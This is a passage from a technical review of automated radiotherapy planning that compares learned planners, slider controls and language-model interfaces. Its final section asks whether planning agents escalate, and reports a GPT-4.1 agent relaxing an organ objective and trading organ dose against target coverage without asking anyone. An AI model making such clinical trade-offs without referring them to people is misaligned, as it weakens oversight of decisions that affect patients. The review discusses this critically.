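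A study at the Beatson West of Scotland Cancer Centre in Glasgow measured how strongly the library determines the result. In *Effectiveness of Multi-Criteria Optimization-based Trade-Off exploration in combination with RapidPlan*, Miguel-Chumacero, Currie and colleagues (2018) trained two RapidPlan models on the same 54 head and neck patients. One was trained on the clinic's own plans, and the other on versions of those plans that the team had first improved with Eclipse's sliders. The team always lowered the dose to the parotids (the largest salivary glands) as far as the target limits allowed, without making the plan worse for the spinal cord or brainstem. Each model then planned 20 new patients without manual intervention.

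| Average over 20 new patients | Clinical plans | Model trained on clinical plans | Model trained on improved plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left parotid, mean dose | 22.9 Gy | 22.3 Gy | 16.8 Gy |
| Right parotid, mean dose | 24.8 Gy | 24.2 Gy | 19.0 Gy |
| Spinal cord with margin, D1 | 37.6 Gy | 36.4 Gy | 31.5 Gy |
| Main target, D95 (share of prescription) | 96.1% | 96.3% | 96.0% |

The two models used the same software and the same patients' anatomy, so the difference of 5.5 Gy in the left parotid comes from the plans in the library. The clinic's limit for the mean parotid dose was 24 Gy, and its own plans averaged close to that. Its planners had probably stopped once they met the limit, and the first model learned to produce similar doses. The extra sparing compromised the targets very little, so the first model's higher parotid dose was mostly avoidable and only to a small extent a real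 trade-off. The second model's plans could also be improved. When the team used the sliders again on them, the left parotid dose fell to 15.0 Gy, with slightly worse coverage of the lymph nodes.

*Knowledge‐based planning for the radiation therapy treatment plan quality assurance* raises the same concern, noting that a model can best predict superior doses only if it was trained on superior plans. Testing how well a model generalises requires new patients, and not every study includes them. In *Optimization of Automated Radiotherapy Planning for Head and Neck Cancers*, published in 2026, all 67 validation plans came from patients who were also represented in the training set.

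A clinic can also set the compromise deliberately. According to *Automated evaluation for rapid implementation of knowledge‐based radiotherapy planning models*, the quality of RapidPlan's output depends largely on the optimisation objectives stored in the model. Sackett, Magliari and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing a flexible urethral sparing SBRT prostate RapidPlan model*, tuned those objectives with a scorecard of 35 measures worth 229 points, written with input from several physicians. They trained the model on 41 prostate cases, scored its plans, adjusted the priorities, and retrained it on the better plans. For the five validation patients who also had an earlier clinical plan, the average score rose from 171.7 to between 185 and 199, depending on the machine and the beam arrangement. Since they used the same scorecard to tune and judge the model, the gain shows that the tuning worked,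 but not that independent doctors would prefer the plans.

Physicians at the University of Kansas wanted a different compromise, with a more even target dose and less sparing of the urethra, so staff there changed the limits and priorities and rewrote the scorecard to match. They could do this because RapidPlan stores such preferences as a list of numbers.

### Predicting a dose and imitating it

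A histogram doesn't show where the dose falls, so newer planners predict the dose in every voxel and then find machine settings by dose mimicking, as RayStation does after navigation. LaDose, the pipeline in *Learning the Dose Manifold* (October 2026), works this way. Its developers, some of whom work for the software company TheraPanacea, used 900 head and neck plans delivered to patients at five centres in three countries between 2018 and 2025. They trained the model on 753 of the plans and tested it on 76.

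Plans from many clinics contain many different compromises, which is a problem for the simplest kind of prediction. Suppose that, for similar anatomy, half the plans give a certain voxel 20 Gy and the other half give it 40 Gy. A network that minimises the squared error looks for the dose $d$ that makes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(20-d)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(40-d)^2$$

as small as possible, and the answer is 30 Gy, which no planner chose. Over a whole scan, such averages blur the steep fall in dose at the edge of the target.

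LaDose instead uses a diffusion model, which generates one plausible dose distribution. During training, the developers add noise to real dose distributions, and a network learns to remove it, given the scan, the contours and the prescription. For a new patient, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in 20 steps. Doing this for every voxel would take too much computation, so another network first compresses the dose distributions 128-fold. The developers trained this network on deliberately disturbed data as well, so that a small error in the compressed version produces a slightly different dose rather than an impossible one. This training lowered the median error from 1.28 to 1.18 Gy.

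A diffusion model could generate several alternative doses for one patient by starting from different noise. The developers fixed the noise so that the same patient always gets the same result. This makes the planner reproducible, but by default the user sees a single compromise rather than the variety in the training data.

On the 76 test patients, LaDose showed no systematic deviation from the delivered plans on any of seven dose measures, while each of the five other models tested deviated on at least three. Its predictions for individual patients could still be wrong in either direction. The predicted near-maximum dose to the brainstem was at least 1.9 Gy too low in a quarter of the test patients and at least 2.3 Gy too high in another quarter. After retraining on a public dataset, LaDose deviated systematically on three measures and underdosed the coldest part of the target by about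 0.8 Gy.

The optimiser then searches for machine settings that minimise

$$\sum_{s \in \text{organs}} \frac{w_s}{|s|} \sum_{i \in s} \max(d_i - \hat{d}_i,\, 0)^2 \;+ \sum_{s \in \text{targets}} \frac{w_s}{|s|} \sum_{i \in s} (d_i - p_s)^2$$

plus a term that discourages needlessly complicated plans. Here $d_i$ is the dose that voxel $i$ would receive, $\hat{d}_i$ is the predicted dose, $p_s$ is the prescription, and $|s|$ is the number of voxels in the structure. If the model predicts 20 Gy for a voxel in an organ, a plan that gives it 25 Gy incurs a penalty and a plan that gives it 15 Gy incurs none. The target's penalty ignores the prediction and uses the prescription. The learned part therefore sets how much sparing to ask for in each organ, and the weights $w_s$ settle what happens when that request conflicts with the prescription. The developers also added fixed dose limits for the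 spinal cord and for the nerves to the arms, which don't depend on the prediction.

For 30 of the test patients, the team compared the finished automatic plans with the delivered ones. The automatic plans lowered the mean dose by a median of 2.4 Gy in the left parotid and 4.1 Gy in the right, and D2 in the spinal cord by 3.8 Gy. D95 in the main target fell by 0.6 Gy. The lower organ doses are surprising at first, since the model had learned to match past plans. The one-sided penalty may explain part of the reduction, because it penalises doses above the prediction but not those below it. The developers say they cannot separate the predictor's contribution from the optimiser's, because they never ran the same optimiser with a different predictor. They also cite an earlier comparison in which the correlation between prediction accuracy and plan quality was only 0.5 to 0.62.

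Errors in the prediction carry over into the plan. If the predicted organ dose is too high, nothing drives the optimiser to spare the organ further. If it is too low, the optimiser aims for a dose that no machine settings can deliver, possibly making another part of the plan worse. Learning from past plans also does not guarantee that a new plan meets the protocol. *Dose-PlanNet* (Mallick, 2026) tested a dose predictor on prostate patients from a prospective trial. The automatic plans met the trial's acceptance criteria in 11 of 14 cases with a moderately shortened treatment and in 9 of 12 with a very short one, so about a quarter failed.

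### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning does not need example plans. A program called an agent makes a change, receives a reward that depends on the result, and over many attempts learns which changes raise the reward.

Madondo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning*, built agents that adjust weights, as a dosimetrist does. Their eight patients were having proton therapy and needed new plans because their anatomy had changed during treatment. Each patient got a separate agent, trained on the original planning scan and on artificial versions of it in which the tumour had grown or shrunk. At each step, the agent receives the dose-volume histograms of up to three targets and twelve organs and picks one of 22 preset changes to the weights. An optimiser then produces a new plan, and a scoring rule $\psi$ gives the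 plan up to 150 points. The reward is the change in score:

$$r_t = \psi(s_{t+1}) - \psi(s_t)$$

When these rewards are added up over a session, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the initial one, apart from a discount on later rewards. If sparing the larynx gains six points and the resulting harm to a parotid loses five, the agent will always make that trade. The scoring rule therefore determines the trade-off between organs. Madondo and colleagues assembled this rule from published criteria and their institution's guidelines, and a clinician could read it and disagree with it before the agent had planned anything.

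On the patients' later scans, the agents raised the average score from 120.8 to 139.6 or 141.5, depending on the learning algorithm. A human planner reached 136.3. The agents were trained only to raise this score, so the comparison favours them.

Head and neck cases have so many adjustable settings that developers usually restrict what an agent can change, and these restrictions also reflect planning choices. Madondo and colleagues describe an earlier planner with 141 possible parameters. Its developers used a dosimetrist's expertise to fix most of them and left the agent eight. Another agent adjusts only the structures that currently have the worst scores. Madondo and colleagues object that difficult cases sometimes require sacrificing an organ to keep the target covered. Such an agent could keep adjusting the plan to spare an organ that an experienced planner would sacrifice.

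Other agents choose the machine settings themselves, usually one beam direction after another. Arberet and colleagues argue that this series of local decisions may miss the best overall plan. In *Learning to Optimize Radiotherapy Plans via Fluence Maps Diffusion Model Generation* (2026), Poles, Arberet and colleagues add that some of these agents choose from a limited set of moves and so cannot explore all leaf positions. These criticisms are plausible, though both papers present competing methods.

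### AIRT: from scan to machine settings in one pass

AIRT (Artificial Intelligence-based Radiotherapy), an end-to-end planner that Arberet and colleagues published in March 2026, plans prostate treatments in which the machine rotates around the patient once. It represents the rotation as 180 beam directions, each with a fluence map that shows how much radiation passes through each part of the beam. A network predicts all 180 maps together, because each voxel's dose is the sum of the doses from all directions and the leaves that shape the beam can move only a limited distance between one direction and the next.

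| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Software crops the scan and contours | 35 ms |
| Dose proposal | A network predicts a plausible dose distribution | 4 ms |
| Projection | Software computes how that dose looks from each direction | 56 ms |
| Fluence prediction | A network turns these views into 180 fluence maps | 18 ms |
| Dose calculation | A network estimates the dose the maps would deliver | 654 ms |
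| Dose error | A formula marks where the dose should change | 1 ms |
| Second projection | Software computes how the errors look from each direction | 55 ms |
| Correction | A network adjusts the fluence maps | 18 ms |
| Transfer | The maps move from the graphics processor to the main processor | 18 ms |
| Leaf sequencing | Fixed rules turn the maps into leaf positions and beam output | 30 ms |

The total is 889 milliseconds on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor, excluding the time to outline the organs and export the plan. Eclipse takes three to five minutes for the corresponding optimisation.

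Nearly three quarters of AIRT's time goes into calculating the dose, which the planner needs for what Arberet and colleagues call dose feedback. The first set of fluence maps tends to give an uneven target dose, since 180 predictions have to fit together. AIRT therefore calculates the resulting dose and computes an error for each target voxel:

$$e_i = \lambda_+ \max(d_i - p,\, 0) - \lambda_- \max(p - d_i,\, 0)$$

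Here $p$ is the prescribed dose, and $\lambda_+$ is larger than $\lambda_-$. If $\lambda_+$ were 2 and $\lambda_-$ were 1, a voxel 1 Gy above the prescribed dose would produce an error of 2, and a voxel 1 Gy below it would produce an error of −1. The correction network then adjusts the maps once, correcting hot spots more strongly than cold spots. The developers set this preference by hand. A user's request for extra organ sparing adds a term to this error.

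A network trained only to reduce this error can produce maps that no machine could deliver. The leaves either block the beam or let it through, so a real fluence map has roughly two levels. To prevent this, the developers added an adversarial loss. They trained a second network to distinguish AIRT's maps from those of Eclipse plans, and penalised AIRT during training when the second network could do so easily. The leaf-sequencing rules can then find the largest continuous opening for each pair of leaves and set the beam's output from the average intensity inside the openings.

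The team also tested AIRT with parts of it removed. Adding the dose feedback and the adversarial loss together improved the homogeneity index from 0.154 to 0.107, by AIRT's own dose calculation. The average D2 of the rectum, a measure of the dose to its hottest part, rose from 28.8 to 30.5 Gy, while the bladder's hardly changed. The developers had asked only for a more even target dose, and none of AIRT's organ settings reflects the higher rectal dose that came with it.

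### Where AIRT's compromises come from

The training set that Arberet and colleagues describe as more than 10,000 prostate cases comes from 1,122 patients. The team made altered copies of each patient's scan and contours by resizing, rotating and deforming them and by varying the margins, which brought the total to 12,302 cases. Eclipse then planned every case automatically with a RapidPlan model, so AIRT learned from the output of another automated planner rather than from the plans doctors had approved for these patients.

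The RapidPlan model was adapted from the one Sackett and colleagues describe. In the original, the target dose is 40 Gy in most of the prostate and 36.25 Gy in the surrounding margin, but only 34.44 Gy where the target overlaps the rectum. For AIRT, the team set all three to 40 Gy. This change gave the rectum less protection in every training plan, and AIRT learned to do the same. AIRT users do not see either set of target doses.

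The main results compare AIRT with the same RapidPlan model on 62 validation cases. The figures below use AcurosXB, the dose calculation in Eclipse.

| Measure | RapidPlan in Eclipse | AIRT | Average difference | Permitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target homogeneity index | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.004 | 0.01 |
| Bladder, mean dose | 7.3 Gy | 7.7 Gy | +0.39 Gy | 1.5 Gy |
| Bladder, D2 | 35.8 Gy | 37.0 Gy | +1.14 Gy | 1.5 Gy |
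| Rectum, mean dose | 5.4 Gy | 5.5 Gy | +0.03 Gy | 1.5 Gy |
| Rectum, D50 | 2.7 Gy | 2.6 Gy | −0.13 Gy | 1.5 Gy |
| Rectum, D2 | 31.4 Gy | 32.5 Gy | +1.14 Gy | 1.5 Gy |

AIRT passed a non-inferiority test on every measure. Such a test checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by less than a margin chosen beforehand, while an ordinary significance test checks for any difference. AIRT's D2 for the bladder was significantly higher (p < 0.001) but still non-inferior (p = 0.03), because the data indicate a real increase that is probably smaller than the 1.5 Gy margin. With a margin of 1 Gy, AIRT would have failed for the hottest part of both the bladder and the rectum, since the average differences exceed 1 Gy. For the rectum's D50, a margin of 1.5 Gy would allow an increase of more than half. The rectum's mean dose barely reflects the increase in its D2.

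The training plans and the comparison plans come from the same RapidPlan model, so the test measures how well AIRT copies that model, not how it compares with a skilled human planner. The team had set aside 60 further patients for testing but reports results on the validation cases. Developers normally use such cases to choose between versions of a model, so the figures may slightly overstate AIRT's performance. The named authors all work for Siemens Healthineers, which owns Varian, the maker of Eclipse and RapidPlan. They mention an independent test at the American Oncology Institute in India, in which AIRT's target coverage was comparable to that of manual plans, but the results were still unpublished.

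AIRT has so far planned only simple cases, with one rotation, one dose level, an intact prostate and no lymph nodes to treat. It would need retraining for other parts of the body and possibly for a machine with leaves of a different width.

Two months later, an overlapping team replaced the single pass with stepwise refinement. Poles and colleagues point out that different machine settings can produce much the same dose, so a network trained to predict one set of them has no single right answer to learn, and that such networks adapt poorly when planning conditions change. Their planner generates fluence maps with a diffusion model and refines them in 100 steps, which takes about 160 seconds. Using 300 steps takes 478 seconds but cuts the average dose error in the target by two thirds. The refinement tries to match a dose distribution supplied to the planner, and it weights a gray of error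 equally in every voxel. The supplied dose therefore sets the compromise between organs, as it largely does in dose mimicking.

### What is opaque, and what anyone can check

AIRT is opaque because it reproduces the compromises in its training plans without stating them. A user could look at the proposed dose and read the formula for hot spots, but cannot find out how much extra rectal dose the system allows for a more even target dose. RapidPlan's objectives and a reinforcement-learning agent's scoring rule are at least written down. *A physics-informed, plug-and-play dose engine for gradient-based radiotherapy treatment planning* (2025) argues that planners that predict machine settings directly are harder to interpret because they don't model how a change in the settings changes the dose. AIRT avoids part of this criticism because it calculates the dose once during planning and uses the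 result to correct its maps.

AIRT exports the finished plan in the standard file format, so a physicist can load it into Eclipse, recalculate the dose with other software, and inspect the result slice by slice. Arberet and colleagues recalculated their plans with four different dose engines, and the choice of engine changed the comparison with Eclipse. By AIRT's own calculation, its target dose was clearly more even than Eclipse's, with a homogeneity index of 0.11 against 0.16, but with AcurosXB both had an index of 0.10.

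Recalculation cannot show whether a better compromise was possible. *Knowledge‐based planning for the radiation therapy treatment plan quality assurance* warns that inferior head and neck plans are likely to pass standard checks, and proposes comparing plans with a knowledge-based prediction. For a learned planner, that prediction has to be based on plans other than the planner's training plans. The RapidPlan model that produced AIRT's training data would predict much the same compromise as AIRT for a new patient, so the comparison would reveal few faults in AIRT's plan.

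## Can a learned planner be steered?

A neural network can take a clinician's preference as an input, alongside the scan and the contours, and several teams have built planners that work this way. A clinic therefore does not have to choose between spending staff time on navigation for every patient and using a trained model that runs without clinician input and fixes the compromise in advance. Establishing whether a clinician can rely on this control is harder, because a slider may change the dose by the wrong amount or in the wrong organ.

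### Training a network to respond to sliders

One way to steer the network is to give it the priorities that a planner would otherwise give to the optimiser. *A Novel Machine Learning Model for Dose Prediction* describes a 2021 prostate model that works this way. It predicts a dose distribution in about 0.05 seconds, so a planner can try new priorities in real time without first calculating a set of plans to blend. Its predictions differed by a few per cent from a real planning system's doses, and changing the priorities produced reasonable trade-offs. The model outputs only a dose, so a conventional optimiser still has to make the plan.

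Gao, Arberet and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, took a different approach with their flexible dose proposer for head and neck cancer. All their reference plans came from one RapidPlan model, so the network could not learn different compromises by copying different planners. Instead, the training software picked random slider values for the evenness of the target dose and for the sparing of each organ, and penalised the network when its prediction did not match them. For one target and one organ, the penalty is

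$$L = |\tilde h - \hat h| + |p - \hat p| + |\tilde w\,u - \hat u|$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the requested homogeneity index and $\hat h$ is the predicted one. The mean doses to the target and the organ are $p$ and $u$ in the reference plan, and $\hat p$ and $\hat u$ in the prediction. The organ slider sets $\tilde w$.

Suppose the reference plan gives a parotid 20 Gy and the software picks $\tilde w = 0.8$. The requested dose is then 16 Gy, and a prediction of 18 Gy incurs a penalty of 2. Other parts of the training penalise departures from the reference dose, which stays at 20 Gy whatever the slider values. These penalties push the prediction back towards 20 Gy, so a request for 20% less dose may well produce a smaller reduction.

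No term checks whether a machine could deliver 16 Gy to that parotid while covering the target. Gao and colleagues first trained part of the network on 31,000 dose distributions to keep the predictions realistic. Without this step, the predictions showed artificial edges around targets and organs. But a dose can look realistic and still be unachievable for a particular patient.

### From the sliders to a finished plan

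Eclipse cannot use a three-dimensional dose as an objective. Gao and colleagues therefore read points off the predicted dose-volume histograms, added margins by fixed rules, and entered the results as ordinary objectives, together with some from a scorecard. They compared the finished plans with RapidPlan's, counting an organ as better or worse if its mean dose differed by more than 1 Gy. The table shows five of the fifteen organs, with any part inside the target excluded.

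| Organ | Rotating beam: better / worse than RapidPlan | Fixed beams: better / worse than RapidPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Oral cavity | 65% / 1% of cases | 50% / 7% of cases |
| Right submandibular gland | 71% / 7% | 48% / 20% |
| Parotid on the tumour's side | 49% / 5% | 14% / 26% |
| Parotid on the other side | 33% / 6% | 10% / 30% |
| Larynx | 30% / 21% | 18% / 41% |

With a rotating beam, the new method did better more often than worse for 14 of the 15 organs, and the target doses were nearly always similar. Gao and colleagues describe the fixed-beam results as consistent with this, but RapidPlan had the advantage for both parotids and the larynx. The extra scorecard objectives may also explain some of the improvement. This comparison tests plan quality and provides no evidence on whether the sliders work.

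The evidence on the sliders comes from one patient, for whom the team made two plans in Eclipse. The team prioritised organ sparing over an even target dose in one plan and reversed that preference in the other.

| Organ | Mean dose, organ sparing preferred | Mean dose, even target preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord with margin | 14.59 Gy | 16.33 Gy |
| Right submandibular gland | 10.01 Gy | 11.51 Gy |
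| Parotid on the tumour's side | 22.03 Gy | 23.40 Gy |
| Parotid on the other side | 4.84 Gy | 5.24 Gy |
| Lips | 13.83 Gy | 13.44 Gy |
| Oral cavity | 28.29 Gy | 28.04 Gy |
| Shoulders | 4.13 Gy | 4.09 Gy |

Preferring organ sparing lowered the mean dose in 13 of the 16 organs that Gao and colleagues list, by up to 1.7 Gy, but raised it in the lips, the oral cavity and the shoulders. These increases are too small to matter much to the patient, and the maximum lip dose fell from 36.6 to 35.3 Gy. The increases could come from radiation that the optimiser moved away from other organs, or from ordinary variation between optimiser runs. Still, they show that a general request for organ sparing does not guarantee sparing in each organ, and a clinician who cared most about the lips would have got a plan that didn't quite match that priority.

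The conversion weakens the target slider in particular. Gao and colleagues take the target's objectives from the prescription, not from the predicted dose. A request for a more even target dose therefore affects the finished plan only indirectly, by changing the organ objectives that compete with the target's objectives.

### Adjusting a prediction after training

LaDose, the diffusion model for head and neck cancer, has controls that need no slider values during training. Its network can predict a dose with or without some of its inputs, and the software exaggerates the difference that each input makes. Leaving aside a similar control for the scan, the calculation is

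$$\text{guided prediction} = A + s_T\,(B - A) + s_O\,(C - B)$$

where $A$ is the prediction from the scan alone, $B$ also uses the target contours, and $C$ uses the organ contours as well. The user sets $s_T$ and $s_O$. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ were 10, 30 and 26 Gy for some voxel, setting both scales to 1 would give 26 Gy, and raising $s_O$ to 2 would give 22 Gy. In practice LaDose applies the formula to compressed doses while it removes the noise, so the final effect is not proportional to the scale.

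*Learning the Dose Manifold* reports modest effects. Raising the target scale from 1.4 to 1.8 increased D99 in the main target by 0.31 Gy and the mean parotid dose by 0.15 Gy. Raising the organ scale to 4, the highest value in the study, lowered the near-maximum dose in the spinal cord by 0.82 Gy and the mean parotid dose by 0.48 Gy, while D99 in the target fell by 0.53 Gy. The developers also generated 144 predictions with different settings for each of 20 patients, and concluded that the scales acted predictably.

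One scale covers all the organs, so a doctor cannot use it to protect the parotids at the expense of the mandible. The target scale has the same weakness as the target slider above, because LaDose's optimiser also takes the target dose from the prescription.

AIRT, the one-second prostate planner, has a separate control for the bladder and for the rectum. The user enters a reduction $s$, and the software adds an error to each voxel of that organ. Because the formula compares the voxel's dose $d_i$ with a goal of $(1-s)d_i$, the error is simply

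$$e_i = d_i - (1-s)\,d_i = s\,d_i$$

A request for 2% less dose gives a voxel at 30 Gy an error of 0.6 Gy and a voxel at 3 Gy an error of 0.06 Gy. Most of the correction goes to the part of the organ nearest the target, which is usually the part worth protecting. The request also creates a conflict where the rectum overlaps the target. A voxel there that receives exactly the prescribed 40 Gy has no target error but a rectum error of 0.8 Gy, which pushes the correction network towards a dose below the prescription.

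Arberet and colleagues trained the correction network with random values of $s$ and call the feature "not yet fully explored". In the test mentioned in the first section, requests of 2% lowered the average dose in the chosen organ and barely affected the other, but made the target dose less even, especially when both controls were used. The published curves cover only the target, the bladder and the rectum. AIRT does not use contours of the bowel or the thigh bones, so a user who spares the bladder cannot control any extra dose they receive.

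### Typed and spoken requests

Clinicians usually tell a planner what they want in words. The proton therapy system in *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (October 2026) accepts such requests in writing. A reinforcement-learning planner first makes five plans for each patient. When the user asks for a change to one of them, a language model looks for another plan closer to the request and proposes objectives and weights based on it. The optimiser runs only after the user confirms the proposal.

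In one case, the user asked for lower doses to the left optic nerve, the optic chiasm (where the optic nerves cross), the left lens and the left parotid, with no loss of target coverage. The current plan limited the optic nerve to 54 Gy. A reference plan had a limit of 26.46 Gy but covered the target poorly, so the model moved only a fifth of the way towards it:

$$0.8 \times 54 + 0.2 \times 26.46 = 48.49 \text{ Gy}$$

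It also proposed raising the weight from 1.0 to 1.5. After optimisation, the near-maximum dose in the nerve fell from 54.6 to 49.1 Gy.

The developers fine-tuned the model on 42 requests they wrote themselves, with answers they corrected by hand, and tested it on eight others. In the table, coverage is the share of the main target that receives the full prescription.

| Request, shortened | What improved | What did not |
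|---|---|---|
| Spare the right parotid | Mean dose fell from 28.8 to 21.1 Gy | Nothing requested |
| Spare the oropharynx and thyroid | Oropharynx mean fell from 45.0 to 42.8 Gy; thyroid V30 fell from 60.5% to 55.6% | Nothing requested |
| Spare four organs and maintain coverage | All four organs | Coverage fell from 94.2% to 93.6% |
| Spare the brainstem, left lens and left parotid | Brainstem dose fell from 59.2 to 56.2 Gy | Left lens dose rose from 10.1 to 12.0 Gy; parotid stayed at 26.9 Gy |
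| Improve coverage and spare one lens | Both lenses | Coverage fell from 89.6% to 89.3% |
| Restore coverage and remove hot spots | Hottest dose fell from 129% to 114% of the prescription | Coverage only rose from 79.9% to 80.0% |
| Improve coverage and reduce hot spots | Coverage rose from 91.6% to 92.9% | Hottest dose rose from 113.3% to 113.7% |
| Spare the left parotid and improve coverage | Parotid mean fell from 30.7 to 21.8 Gy | Coverage fell from 93.0% to 92.9% |

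In four of the eight cases, something the user had asked to improve got worse. Some of these changes were tiny, and some of the requests were probably impossible to meet in full. The last case also had a larger side effect, a fall from 98.2% to 96.9% in coverage of a second target with a lower prescription. The paper does not mention this fall when it calls the exchange worthwhile.

Confirmation gives the user less control than it appears to, because the user approves new limits and weights before anyone knows what doses they will produce. The developers gave the request about the optic nerve to the original language model too. Like the fine-tuned model, it proposed higher weights for all four organs and for the target, but its plan cut target coverage from 94% to 85%. An attentive user could have spotted one mistake, since the proposal limited part of the target to 66 Gy although the target's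 minimum was 67.32 Gy. But few people could have predicted the loss of coverage from the list of weights. It would be safer to ask for confirmation again after optimisation, with the old and new doses side by side. (The plans also lack robust optimisation, which keeps a proton plan acceptable if the patient lies slightly out of position or the protons stop at a slightly different depth.)

*Human-like AI-based Auto-Field-in-Field Whole-Brain Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Jafar, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests spoken requests on a much simpler treatment, in which two opposing beams irradiate the whole brain. Small neural networks choose the settings for an automatic planning function in RayStation. If the user is dissatisfied, one model transcribes the spoken comment and GPT-4o converts it into a short structured statement, such as "target coverage: bad". The software then tries other settings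 for the priority of target coverage and the number of smaller fields added to each beam. It keeps the original plan if none meets the request.

The paper shows two examples, both with comments from a medical physicist. After a complaint about coverage, the brain's D95 rose from 28.5 to 30.2 Gy, just above the prescribed 30 Gy, and the mean eye doses rose by 0.2 Gy. After a complaint about the eyes, their mean doses fell from 23.3 and 19.6 Gy to 18.9 and 15.6 Gy, and D95 fell from 30.9 to 30.1 Gy. Both requests worked, but the planner has only two settings, with at most twelve combinations, and a conversational interface can easily accept requests that these settings cannot carry out. For example, Jafar and colleagues give "reduce hotspots in the parietal region" as an instruction, but neither setting lets the software choose a region.

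### Should physicians instruct the planner directly?

Jafar and Jia propose making such conversations the normal way of planning. One module would judge plans against guidelines and the physician's preferences, another would operate the planning system, and a third would handle the conversation and ask for clarification when necessary. The physician would give feedback directly to the software and would still approve the plan. Human planners would concentrate on cases too complex for the software.

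Their main argument is that the current workflow passes the physician's wishes through another person, which takes time and allows misunderstandings. They contrast this with aviation, where the pilot manages the automation directly. The argument is good when the changes are routine. But a dosimetrist also knows which requests are unrealistic and can suggest a compromise before anyone runs the optimiser, and the software would also have to replace that knowledge.

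The module that judges plans would learn a physician's preferences from previously approved plans and favour new plans most likely to be approved. Jafar and Jia acknowledge that physicians sometimes approve inferior plans because of time pressure or poor communication. A system trained on these approvals could learn to treat rushed decisions as preferences. They propose giving current guidelines priority and letting physicians explore more plans, which is sensible but untested. They also warn about invented outputs, badly designed rewards and biased training data, and call for offline testing, pilot studies and eventually prospective multi-centre evaluation.

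### Five tests of control

A control should first of all move each patient's plan in the requested direction. If a bladder control lowered the dose by 1 Gy in 50 patients and raised it by 1 Gy in 10, the average would still fall by 0.67 Gy, and a graph of averages would not show the 10 failures.

The size of the change should also be predictable. If a request for a 10% reduction always produces a 4% reduction, the clinician can learn to ask for more. This is harder when the same request produces anything from 0% to 12%, even if the average is 6%. Researchers could test predictability by plotting the achieved change against the requested change for every patient and reporting the spread.

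Checks for side effects need to cover more than the organs with sliders, because dose removed from one place may reappear in tissue that nobody is monitoring. A control trained on ordinary patients may also fail in someone with a very large target or an unusual overlap between target and organ, and these may be the patients whose plans a doctor most wants to adjust. Finally, the control's effect has to remain after the plan is converted into machine settings and the dose is calculated accurately.

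| Planner | Right direction | Predictable amount | Side effects | Unusual anatomy | Deliverable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible dose proposer | One patient, 13 of 16 organs | Not tested | Organ doses in one patient | Not tested | Yes, in Eclipse |
| LaDose | Yes, on average | Average effects only | Target and four organs | Not tested | No, predicted doses only |
| AIRT | Yes, on average in 62 patients | Not tested | Target, bladder and rectum | Not tested | Yes, but with its own dose calculation |
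| Proton system | Mixed, in eight requests | Not tested | Targets and organs in each case | Not tested | Yes, but without robust optimisation |
| Whole-brain planner | Yes, in two requests | Not tested | Target, eyes and lenses | Not tested | Yes, in RayStation |

The LaDose and AIRT papers test ordinary plans across different tumour sites or target sizes, but they do not test the controls in the same way. Nobody has yet shown that a learned control changes the dose by a predictable amount in individual patients. This is more a gap in the evidence than a reason to think predictable control impossible, and publishing the results for each of the 62 AIRT patients could fill much of that gap.

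### How learned controls compare with Pareto navigation

Pareto navigation meets several of these tests by design. An optimiser calculates the plans for each patient, so the method does not depend on training data that may not cover unusual anatomy. When a user moves one slider, the others show how much the choice worsens the other objectives. The slider stops when no plan in the set can meet the request. Gao and colleagues instead chose the range of their sliders before training, so a user can select a value that no plan for that patient could achieve.

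Navigation is not exact either, since conversion shifts the doses a little and repeated calculations can give different results for what is achievable. The dose to an organ without a slider can also rise unnoticed. But researchers have measured the conversion error in ten patients, and it is small enough for most decisions. For learned controls, the closest equivalent evidence comes from two plans for a single patient.

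Some designs keep the optimiser and change only how the user communicates with it. Two examples are for high-dose-rate brachytherapy, in which a radioactive source pauses at chosen positions inside the patient. *Interactive Treatment Planning in High Dose-Rate Brachytherapy for Gynecological Cancer* (2021) provides five sliders that set the optimiser's weights for the target and four organs. The optimiser still calculates every plan, but the user cannot tell from a weight what dose to expect. *ALMo* (2026) provides sliders for setting an aim and a limit for each dose measure. It estimates the clinician's preferences from these adjustments and uses them to choose which Pareto-optimal plans to show. Because the learned part describes the clinician's preferences, a mistake in it leads to a less relevant selection of plans, not an impossible dose. However, *ALMo* treats an untouched slider as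 confirmation of its current value, when a busy clinician may not have looked at it.

Speed could make up for some of the unpredictability of learned controls. AIRT needs less than a second per plan, so it could generate plans at dozens of settings in a minute and the clinician could see the resulting doses. Arberet and colleagues envisage clinicians comparing several candidates during a single session. Clinicians would not have to guess what a 2% request does, provided a clinical dose engine recalculated the candidates first. Software could also discard any candidate that is worse than another on every goal.

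But the remaining candidates would all come from the same network, and they might all be worse than a plan that an optimiser could find. In Glasgow, planners used the better of two RapidPlan models and then lowered the left parotid dose by a further 1.8 Gy with Eclipse's sliders. To check whether any goal could still improve without worsening another, a clinic could run a conventional optimiser from the chosen candidate, which would take a few minutes.

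## Do planning agents know when to stop and ask?

A language-model agent can operate a planning system much as a dosimetrist does. In *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy*, a user requests and confirms each change, but other agents plan with nobody involved until the end. An agent working alone has to judge whether the goals are achievable and when the plan is good enough. It may also need to escalate, or stop and refer the case to a person. The finished dose distribution is weak evidence about these decisions, since a plan can miss a goal because the request was impossible or because the agent planned poorly.

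### How an agent plans alone

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, connected GPT-4.1 to Eclipse and had it plan 20 head and neck cases. In each round, software reads the current doses, the objectives and each objective's share of the total penalty from Eclipse. A separate tool calculates how far each dose is from its goal, so the model does not have to do the arithmetic. The model receives these figures and the results of all earlier rounds, writes out its reasoning and proposes new objectives. Eclipse then optimises the plan again.

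In one case, the mandible (lower jaw) was supposed to receive no more than 70 Gy. The agent lowered the objective as far as 58 Gy, but the dose stayed at about 70 Gy while the penalty rose sharply. The agent concluded that lowering the objective further might reduce target coverage, so it relaxed the objective. A dosimetrist might well have done the same, but the agent made this trade-off between organ and target without asking anyone.

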